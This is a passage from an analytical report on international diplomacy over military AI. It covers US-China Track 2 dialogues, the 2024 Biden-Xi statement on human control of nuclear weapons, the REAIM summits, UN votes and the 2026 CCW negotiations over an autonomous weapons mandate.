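Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the Track 2 talks around 2020. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, he recalled that the Americans and Chinese were then developing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He said they were "talking past each other" until both sides put their definitions in writing. Shanahan probably worked on the code.

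The group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the first official US-China talks on AI, which were held in Geneva. Shanahan said its purpose was to hold candid discussions that the governments might not be able to hold themselves. He hoped these would inform official talks on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command and control. The American team planned to finalise proposed standards for testing military AI. It had already met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices and expected to brief them on the outcome.

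A former senior US official explained how the group came to work on testing. The Chinese participants had preferred to discuss broad principles, so the organisers gave everyone a hypothetical case in which one country's weapon hits another country's aircraft and kills the pilot. The first country says its algorithm made a mistake. In a tense period, the second country would not believe this, and the first could not prove it without detailed records of how it had designed and tested the weapon. The official said the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that principles were not enough.

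The exchanges were sometimes bitter. The former official recalled that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a system that was 75 percent safe would be good enough. When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked, possibly as a joke, "What's the cost of that? One dead American?"

The group also considered what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other lead an investigation into its armed forces, so the participants tried to write common standards for each country's own investigation. The standards would include keeping the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed the fault.

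Much of this reappears in a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024 after nearly two years of Track 2 discussion. Its subject and timing suggest that the Thailand meeting contributed to it. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary by the Center for a New American Security, lists 22 practices, such as testing a system in conditions as close as possible to those of its use and checking for new hazards before using it somewhere different. It also recommends that high-risk autonomous weapons have failsafe modes, and that governments consider common standards for investigating serious incidents and whether some of the practices could form the basis of a binding instrument.

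CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also brought Chinese and European experts together for four meetings in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, a military AI system that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian ship. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that future meetings include observers from defence and foreign policy institutions, which would move the series closer to Track 1.5.

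### Russian participants

Little is publicly known about Russian participation in these talks. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a policy institute in Moscow, was a member of the Berlin panel in 2017 and took part in its October meeting. The Center for a New American Security says the international delegation at earlier meetings in the testing dialogue included people from Russia, but it does not name them. It mentions no Russians in its description of the group that completed the white paper in December 2024.

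Russia had a small presence in these talks for a country that can block any decision in the expert group. No public evidence suggests that the Russian participants had as much access to their leaders as Velikhov had in the 1980s, or that they gave their government ideas it did not already have from its diplomats in Geneva.

### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. The presidents also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

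The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an idea that passed from the American-Chinese dialogues into official policy, because experts from both countries had already agreed on nearly the same principle. In April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, Brookings reported that the two teams had built "a common understanding" that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They may have reached this understanding much earlier. Schneider recalled that AI and nuclear use featured in the first scenarios the teams tried, although Fu and Allen did not list the principle among their points of agreement in 2020.

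But American officials were already pursuing the idea ten months before Brookings published the teams' common understanding. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States would seek a global accord to prevent AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Washington therefore did not need a Track 2 dialogue to suggest the principle. It is unclear whether the dialogue helped persuade Beijing.

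China took a long time to agree. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) noted that experts doubted they would, since neither country seemed willing to accept a binding limit. The presidents agreed only to start official talks on AI. Those talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no significant results, as Sullivan later acknowledged.

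In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, China declined to sign a non-binding document that called for human control "for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2024). The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have accepted a narrower commitment in Lima than the one it refused in Seoul, although it could have had other objections to the Seoul document. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that in October the Biden administration issued a memorandum that prohibited using AI to bypass existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons.

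Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing, China would also openly break with Russia's position. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but does not credit them with the statement. Kahl said his team was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the experts agreed, but he did not claim that the experts had caused it.

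The dialogue may still have made it easier for China to accept an American proposal, but the evidence supports no stronger claim. Chinese scholars had discussed the principle with well-connected Americans and sent reports to their government, which may have reassured officials that the proposal was not a trap. But China refused to sign in Seoul after the experts had already agreed, so their agreement was not enough by itself. Nobody in the Chinese foreign ministry has published an account like the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev's, which would show what officials did with the scholars' reports.

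A participant in the Thailand meeting made a different claim, telling DefenseScoop anonymously that without Track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. The participant said officials needed to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, since Fu had publicly called for official talks in 2020. But the idea had more than one source, as a US national commission on AI had also recommended in March 2021 that the Pentagon discuss AI and crisis stability with the Chinese military.

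The 2024 statement imposes no legal obligation and does not mention autonomous weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning or to advise decision-makers. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Some members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have since proposed limits that build on the 2024 principle.

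### Objections to the dialogues

Critics doubt that the Chinese participants are independent. CISS says it carries out research commissioned by ministries, including the foreign ministry, and its team includes state think tank staff and retired officers. Such people are unlikely to contradict government policy on a sensitive subject. They have some freedom on other subjects. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Lu argued that current methods would not lead to human-level AI, and Xiao said that Chinese experts were divided on the question. Their connections are also useful, because they allow the participants to report to officials.

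A harder problem is that the reports may not reach the people who control the weapons. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, revealed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss AI risks, and both times it refused to put the subject on the agenda. China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party and do not answer to the foreign ministry. Allen argued in 2022 that China gained a good reputation by calling for dialogue without having to take part in it. The retired colonels on the CISS team may have friends in the military, but nothing shows that serving commanders have adopted their ideas.

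Participants could also disclose AI capabilities that governments want to keep confidential, a risk raised in *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The former senior official in the Thailand talks assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans and said, "That's okay." The Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing, and a report through Chinese intelligence would get it there faster. This reasoning applies only to what they meant to convey, and they could still have revealed secrets by accident.

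American participants have a different weakness. The former official described briefing old colleagues "over a beer", which works only while those colleagues are still in government. Kahl had served under Biden, whose administration ended in January 2025. Still, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had begun under President Donald Trump and continued through the change of party to Biden. Retired officers such as Shanahan can also speak to serving officers and career civil servants, who usually stay in their jobs when a president leaves. These contacts can keep an idea under discussion, but changing policy also requires access to the new president's advisers.

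Because the talks are secret, outsiders can hardly evaluate them. Most of what is known comes from participants and their institutions, who want the talks to continue and often speak anonymously. They defend the secrecy by saying that people would not have spoken frankly in public. Meserole said that the promise to publish nothing at first took pressure off the early rounds. Some participants still wanted more openness, and at the fifth round of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue several experts urged the teams to make their findings public. The glossary and the white paper let readers judge the quality of the work, but readers still cannot tell what officials learned from the confidential reports or whether they acted on them.

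Supporters of a treaty might object that most of these dialogues aim at crisis stability, which means preventing an accident or a misunderstanding from leading to war. Fu wrote in 2020 that a total ban on AI weapons would be hard to reach and that making them comply with existing law might be more practical. That is close to the American position in Geneva, so the dialogue put little pressure on either government to accept a ban. Its members could reply that they were working on problems any treaty would have to solve. Both countries would need to understand a treaty's terms in the same way, and if it required states to test their weapons, the December 2024 paper would suggest what those tests should include. But the American-Chinese groups left it to governments to decide whether any of this should become binding, whereas the Berlin panel had told the expert group that states needed to take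 regulatory action.

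## Talks outside the weapons convention, 2023 to October 2026

Governments were opening new official forums while experts from rival states met in private. Many governments had concluded that the weapons convention would never produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Minor wrote that the convention's parties would not agree on a mandate to negotiate, because certain states kept blocking one. About a third of the UN's members have also never joined the convention, so they had no vote in the expert group.

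The expert group also had little to say about police use of autonomous weapons, or about systems like Israel's Lavender that only recommend targets.

Austria and its partners took the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Netherlands and South Korea pursued separate talks on military AI as a whole, first at summits outside the UN and later in the Assembly as well.

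### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. According to Just Security, the Netherlands wanted to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and include companies and researchers. The organisers opened the summits to every state except Russia, which they excluded because it had invaded Ukraine. Each summit produced a non-binding document that governments could choose to endorse, so a state that disliked the text could not stop others from endorsing it.

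The United States and China both endorsed the document from The Hague but have not endorsed the same one since. According to Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the Blueprint for Action at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. China declined to sign. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its Pathways to Action, and the United States, China and Israel were among those that did not.

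A government gives up little by signing a non-binding document, so the refusals are more informative than the signatures. The text from A Coruña was meant to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice, which may have made it harder to accept than a general statement. But the United States had also changed presidents since Seoul, and in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove bureaucratic obstacles to the military use of AI.

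Hiebert thinks the middle powers should carry on anyway and keep a code of conduct ready for when the military powers see its value. He quotes Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned that multilateral negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" while armed forces hurry to adopt AI.

In June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth summit, in Nairobi in April 2027, though some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected the summits the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI, and that the summits attract private companies, which seldom attend disarmament meetings.

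### The summits' expert commission

A global commission of experts that advised the REAIM process published its report in September 2025, five months before the summit in A Coruña. It recommended that military AI comply with international law, that people remain responsible for a system from design and testing through use, and that no AI program be able to authorise a nuclear strike. The commission also proposed a permanent multilateral dialogue and a network of specialists who would share knowledge and help states that lack expertise.

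The governments then worked the commission's recommendations into the Pathways to Action. This is a much clearer example of recommendations reaching an official text than any from the American-Chinese dialogues.

It was also an easier case. The commission existed to inform the summits, so its ideas did not have to get past a sceptical ministry, as the physicists' ideas did in Moscow in the 1960s. Some of its ideas were already familiar to the governments, since the Seoul document had called for human control over actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text that took up the commission's ideas. As in the Israeli-Palestinian cases where transfer stalled, the experts' ideas mostly reached one side, the governments that already agreed with them.

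### The American declaration

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of voluntary practices for armed forces, and held meetings with the states that endorsed it. Just Security reports that the declaration had gained "considerable traction among like-minded states" by the time the United States suspended its work on it.

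American diplomats still say they prefer voluntary guidelines for autonomous weapons to a treaty. But their government has stopped promoting the voluntary text it wrote, so other states can reasonably ask how much effort it would put into a new one.

### Military AI reaches the General Assembly

In June 2025 the UN Secretary-General published a first report on AI in the military domain. That autumn the Netherlands and South Korea proposed that states spend only three days discussing it in Geneva in 2026. According to the UN transcript of the First Committee's meeting on 6 November 2025, a sponsor explained that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies, and added, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint".

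Even so, the United States and Russia opposed the proposal. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it, while China voted in favour. The American delegation objected that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty.

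On the same day the Assembly adopted a new resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which called for people to keep control and oversight of these systems. The vote was far more divided, with 118 for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. A year earlier Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution went further, since command and communications systems involve much more than that decision.

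The dispute over the UN's role soon spread to the UN Disarmament Commission, a body open to all UN members that discusses disarmament and makes recommendations by consensus. Many states wanted its 2026 session to agree on recommendations about emerging technologies and international security. The United States opposed putting the topic on the agenda, again citing sovereignty. Without an agreed agenda, the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

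### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The exchanges on military AI took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed the American Maven Smart System, which had helped US forces identify targets in Iran between February and April, as well as programs that recommend courses of action to commanders.

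Many delegations and campaign groups worried more about AI speeding up strikes than about machines that attack by themselves. They feared that wars would escalate by accident and that more civilians would die. If AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, the officer approving the strike has less time to notice an error, and the other side has less time to work out whether an attack was deliberate. Many participants also insisted that people, not machines, must make decisions about nuclear weapons.

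The most demanding proposal was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which would go well beyond a treaty on autonomous weapons because it would cover tools like Maven even when a person approves every strike. Others suggested exchanges of information, or a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative was, in Klare's words, "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". The participants reached no consensus on any proposal, though they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

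Most states wanted the UN to set up a permanent process, according to Just Security. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Several thought it would achieve more if it focused on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

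Russia took part and submitted a working paper saying it did not object to a multilateral dialogue on military AI, provided it was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. Russia called the REAIM process "destructive", an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. It proposed the Disarmament Commission as the right forum, which it thought could agree on practical guiding principles. The United States had just prevented the commission from meeting formally, and Just Security suspects the proposal was partly mischievous. Russia would have lost nothing if the others had accepted the proposal, since it could have blocked any text in the commission.

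China supported a new UN process and criticised the absent Americans for weak oversight of their AI companies. At REAIM, by contrast, it has endorsed nothing since 2023. Supporting a UN process commits China to little, however, while the outcome is undecided. Just Security expects China to be cautious about any rule that would limit its current military advantages.

Just Security's contributors also considered how to bring in the United States and Russia. They suggested that both might engage with a forum that required consensus for any outcome, because they could then block whatever crossed their red lines. But the new forum would then have the same rule that had led many states to seek talks outside the weapons convention. The alternative is to decide by majority vote and keep the forum open to every state. On that view, a forum is universal if every state may take part, whether or not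 all of them do.

Timing was a further problem, because the First Committee meets in October and the parties to the weapons convention were not due to decide the expert group's future until November. If the Assembly launched a new process first, it might undercut the expert group, but waiting would mean losing a year. Recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space had also left smaller delegations short of people to send to new talks.

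### UNIDIR's new centre

On 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security for research, dialogue and training. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all given it money. The United States thus helped to fund a UN centre on a subject it had refused to discuss at the UN that week, but a research centre cannot adopt rules, so governments risk little by funding one.

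In October 2026 UNIDIR announced voluntary guidelines for the defence industry and a new forum, within the centre, for governments, companies, academics and others who work on military AI. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. In a lecture at Tsinghua University that summer, he had conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). But he thought countries broadly agreed that the law of war applies to AI weapons, that people must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. The votes of December 2025 suggest that this agreement weakens when it is written into a resolution.

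### Autonomous weapons in the Assembly, 2023 and 2024

Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023 with 43 other states. It built on a joint statement that 70 states had made in the First Committee a year earlier (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The resolution cited an urgent need to address the problems these weapons raise, requested a report from the Secretary-General, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2024.

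The First Committee approved the draft resolution in November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's representative said after voting in favour that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. The United States also voted in favour, while Russia and India voted against. Russia also opposed four of the paragraphs individually, according to the UN General Assembly's official record. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December.

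The next resolution, 79/62 of 2 December 2024, called for consultations in New York in 2025. These would be the first talks on autonomous weapons to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the fifteen states that abstained. They included China, India, Israel, Ukraine and five NATO members in eastern Europe: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. Four of those five have since left the treaty banning landmines. But of Ukraine and the five NATO members, only Poland abstained again in the 2025 vote.

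### The New York consultations of May 2025

Ninety-six states attended the consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The expert group in Geneva often attracts at least as many, even though more states had the right to speak at the New York meeting and every UN member has a mission in that city, while some have none in Geneva.

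Secretary-General Guterres and the president of the ICRC opened the meeting, and both called for a binding treaty. In den Bosch reported on the expert group's progress. Specialists then briefed delegates on the legal, humanitarian, security, technical and ethical aspects of autonomous weapons, and states questioned them after each briefing. Delegates could also discuss matters the expert group largely leaves aside, such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups.

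Austria's head of arms control, Alexander Kmentt, had warned beforehand that time was "really running out", the newspaper Dawn reported. According to data it cited from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a treaty, Russia had sent some 3,000 Veter drones, able to find and attack targets by themselves, to the front in Ukraine. Minor, writing the same month, was more careful, finding that drones advertised as autonomous still seemed, on public evidence, to be under direct human control when choosing and striking targets. Both statements can be true, since soldiers can keep direct control of drones that are able to attack by themselves.

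Dawn also quoted a Pentagon spokesperson, who said the United States was not convinced that existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones. Campaigners had hoped the meeting would put pressure on such governments, but it did not lead to a new negotiation. Bruun and colleagues report that some states liked the Assembly because it is more inclusive and does not need consensus, but that most still considered the weapons convention the best forum for now. They wanted the talks in New York to complement those in Geneva, where the expert group still had more than a year of its mandate left.

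### How the major powers voted

The 2025 resolution reflected that preference. It called on the parties to the weapons convention to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and created no new process. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 sponsors of the draft, including Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Sierra Leone and Kiribati, which has only observer status in the expert group. The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

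The resolution was the first of the series that the United States opposed. Israel, which had abstained twice, also voted against it.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India | Israel | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164, 5, 8 | For | Against | Abstained | Against | Abstained | For |
| 2024, full Assembly | 166, 3, 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | For |
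| 2025, full Assembly | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Against | For or absent |
| 2026, First Committee | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against | Not against | Not against | Against | Not against |

The UN's summary of the 2025 vote lists only the states that opposed the text or abstained. India and the United Kingdom are not listed, so each either voted for the text or did not vote. For 2026, the table shows only that China, India and the United Kingdom were not among the five opponents.

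Small changes in the vote totals mean little, because the First Committee votes in the autumn and the full Assembly votes again in December, when different delegations may be absent. Support for the 2023 resolution fell from 164 votes in the committee to 152 in the Assembly. In 2024 the total rose from 161 to 166 because five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes only in the Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

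The changes by individual powers are more significant. The United States moved from support to opposition after its change of president. India opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second, and neither opposed nor abstained on the third. Russia has voted no every time. China abstained on all three resolutions the Assembly adopted, although it says it would support a treaty banning weapons that meet its own narrow definition of "unacceptable".

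### The vote of 29 October 2026

The First Committee took up the subject again in October 2026, a few weeks before the convention's Review Conference. Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted the negotiations to have a fixed end date, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

On 29 October the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a text that called on the convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

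In three years the sponsors went from asking for a report to asking for negotiations, and they lost almost no support. In committee, 164 states voted for the first text and 163 for the fourth. The open-ended word "instrument" helped, because a government could vote yes without promising to accept binding rules. The 130 or so countries that have said they want a new treaty are therefore a better measure of support for one than the 163 votes.

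Only the parties to the convention, which include the United States, Russia and Israel, could give the expert group a new mandate. Belgium had warned the committee earlier in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention's ability to deal with current threats.

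## The Geneva decisions of September and November 2026

The expert group began the last session of its three-year mandate on 31 August 2026. It had to produce a report for the Review Conference, which would decide in November what the group should do next. Most states got less than they wanted from both meetings, and the decisive bargaining at both took place in private.

### The expert group's last week

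On the morning of Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch gave delegates a revised draft of the report and explained his changes, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

In den Bosch had deleted one paragraph entirely, the former paragraph 34, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations refused to accept the word "shall" in it, because treaties use "shall" to impose duties. He did not want to replace "shall" with "should", which might have made existing legal obligations sound optional. He said the matter could come back in future negotiations.

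In den Bosch also softened a paragraph that had asked states to ensure an understanding of the weapons. He thought that was difficult to ensure, so the new version asked only that the weapons "can be understood". A state could arguably comply by issuing a clear manual, even if the operator never read it.

Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" but warned that further deletions could cause the whole package to fail. Brazil said any further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium said "the only way to build from here is up". Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss of paragraph 34.

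The United States and Russia both sounded cooperative. Switzerland had proposed three tests for the draft: it should be legally sound, keep the two-tier approach of bans and regulations, and give the next phase of work a strong enough basis. The American delegate said the draft seemed to pass the second and third tests, and described the remaining legal corrections as "really a technical exercise". Russia called the draft a step in the right direction but said it had not yet had time to examine the new passages.

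In den Bosch then moved the hardest part, paragraphs 34 to 37 in the new numbering, from the public meeting to an informal session that evening. These paragraphs covered the role of people. He also asked delegates to leave paragraph 25, the description of the weapons, alone for the moment because he was still thinking about it.

### What the group cut and what it kept

In the final hours, meeting in closed session, the group dropped references to "predictable" and "reliable" operation, ethical considerations, and human review of targets selected by AI. Armenia had welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability as late as Thursday. Acheson reports that participants in an online consultation in January noticed that the text lacked language on predictability and reliability, so the group seems to have added it during the year and then removed it.

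A weapon can be reliable, working as its designers intended every time, without being predictable, which means doing what its user expects. A drone could reliably attack every object that matches its target profile and still surprise a commander who didn't know that a school bus would match it. Human review of AI-selected targets would have addressed hasty approvals like those reported with Israel's Lavender system. The reference to ethics mattered most to states and campaigners who want to ban weapons that target people, since their case rests partly on human dignity.

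The main changes whose wording is public are these:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "human judgment and control" (late August 2026) | "control and human judgment", in In den Bosch's description |
| Understanding the weapon | States ensure an understanding of it (before 3 September) | Its use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
| Unpredictable weapons | A ban on systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit (December 2025) | No such ban |
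| Manufacturing and other matters | A separate paragraph, with "shall" (before 3 September) | Deleted |

The new word order in the first row could let a government argue that "control" includes control by software. The August draft applied "human" to both judgment and control, but In den Bosch's phrase applies it only to judgment.

In den Bosch presented the report a week later to the committee preparing the Review Conference, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said every delegation had made difficult concessions. Austria told the same meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

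Austria did not name those delegations. Løvold writes that American and Russian representatives pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions, and cites a person familiar with the talks who told the Washington Post that "it was death by a thousand paper cuts". This fits the American delegate's remark on Thursday about technical legal corrections. A lawyer can defend each correction as more accurate, but enough of them may still weaken the text considerably.

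The report did retain some practical measures. According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), states should:

- operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control;
- limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable a system;
- guard against biased data and AI models, and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too much.

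It also affirms that nobody can transfer responsibility for using the weapons to a machine, which the group had already agreed in 2019.

In a working paper for the Review Conference, the ICRC wrote that the group had failed to agree on the substance of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. It said negotiators still needed to take up bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped before the final text.

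In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also thought the report understated the group's progress, but found it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus. The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the text was not yet public.

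The group made two recommendations to the Review Conference. It asked the parties to "consider and endorse" the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus on the "possible modalities" of the group's future work. Neither recommendation mentions negotiations, so the report gave supporters of a treaty some agreed text to work from but no commitment to use it.

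### Three proposals for the next mandate

Governments set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that people must control the weapons, but said each state should choose how to do so. China hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate and the United Kingdom wanted one that could "command broad support", but neither asked for treaty negotiations.

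In October, Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed their one-year plan for a protocol. They argued in a later working paper that states should settle the remaining issues during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions first.

Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, was due to chair the Review Conference committee on autonomous weapons. On 23 October he released a draft mandate of his own. Løvold reports that it kept the goal of a protocol but gave negotiators an extra year, with 15 days of meetings in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Five days later, Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, began closed consultations with missions in Geneva.

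Campaigners thought Schialer's timetable was too slow. Stop Killer Robots wanted negotiations to finish within a year, and said that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". On 29 October, 163 states in the First Committee called on the convention's parties to move on to negotiations, but that vote could not bind the Review Conference.

The United States presented its alternative on 4 November, according to 日本時事新聞. It proposed a five-year mandate to write a non-binding instrument, arguing that a voluntary text would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its arguments that autonomy can spare civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

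| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2028 | 15 in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report to the Review Conference in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the annual meeting in 2028 | 10 in each of 2027 and 2028 |

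The American argument about speed has some merit, because a protocol can take years to come into force and states can amend it only by reaching another agreement. But under the American plan, governments would not have had even a first version of the voluntary text until the end of 2029, a year after Schialer's deadline for a draft treaty.

### The week of 16 November

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers, the outside states and organisations that may attend but not vote. The parties had faced procedural disputes involving observers before. They had shortened their 2025 annual meeting to 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

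The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so it could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. The parties also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration. The conference's final document records these failures but not who objected or why.

Delegates kept discussing the mandate anyway. By midweek, campaigners had counted 98 states on their side, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, which is a looser test. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

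That majority could not protect the text. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and he criticised the emerging deal to reporters before the talks had ended, so his judgments need some caution. But he quotes the successive drafts in detail, and Reuters saw a draft with similar language.

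By Thursday evening, every operative part of Schialer's proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. The text included "consider and formulate", the verbs of the old mandate, as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

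Those two words would have required supporters of new rules to show that existing law was insufficient before they could propose, for example, a ban on weapons that target people. Under the consensus rule, a single state could have said that they had not shown this.

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was, since the convention is already a framework to which states add protocols. It could mean a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the specific limits for later. The draft would have "specified" and "codified" the existing law, and developed further rules "where appropriate".

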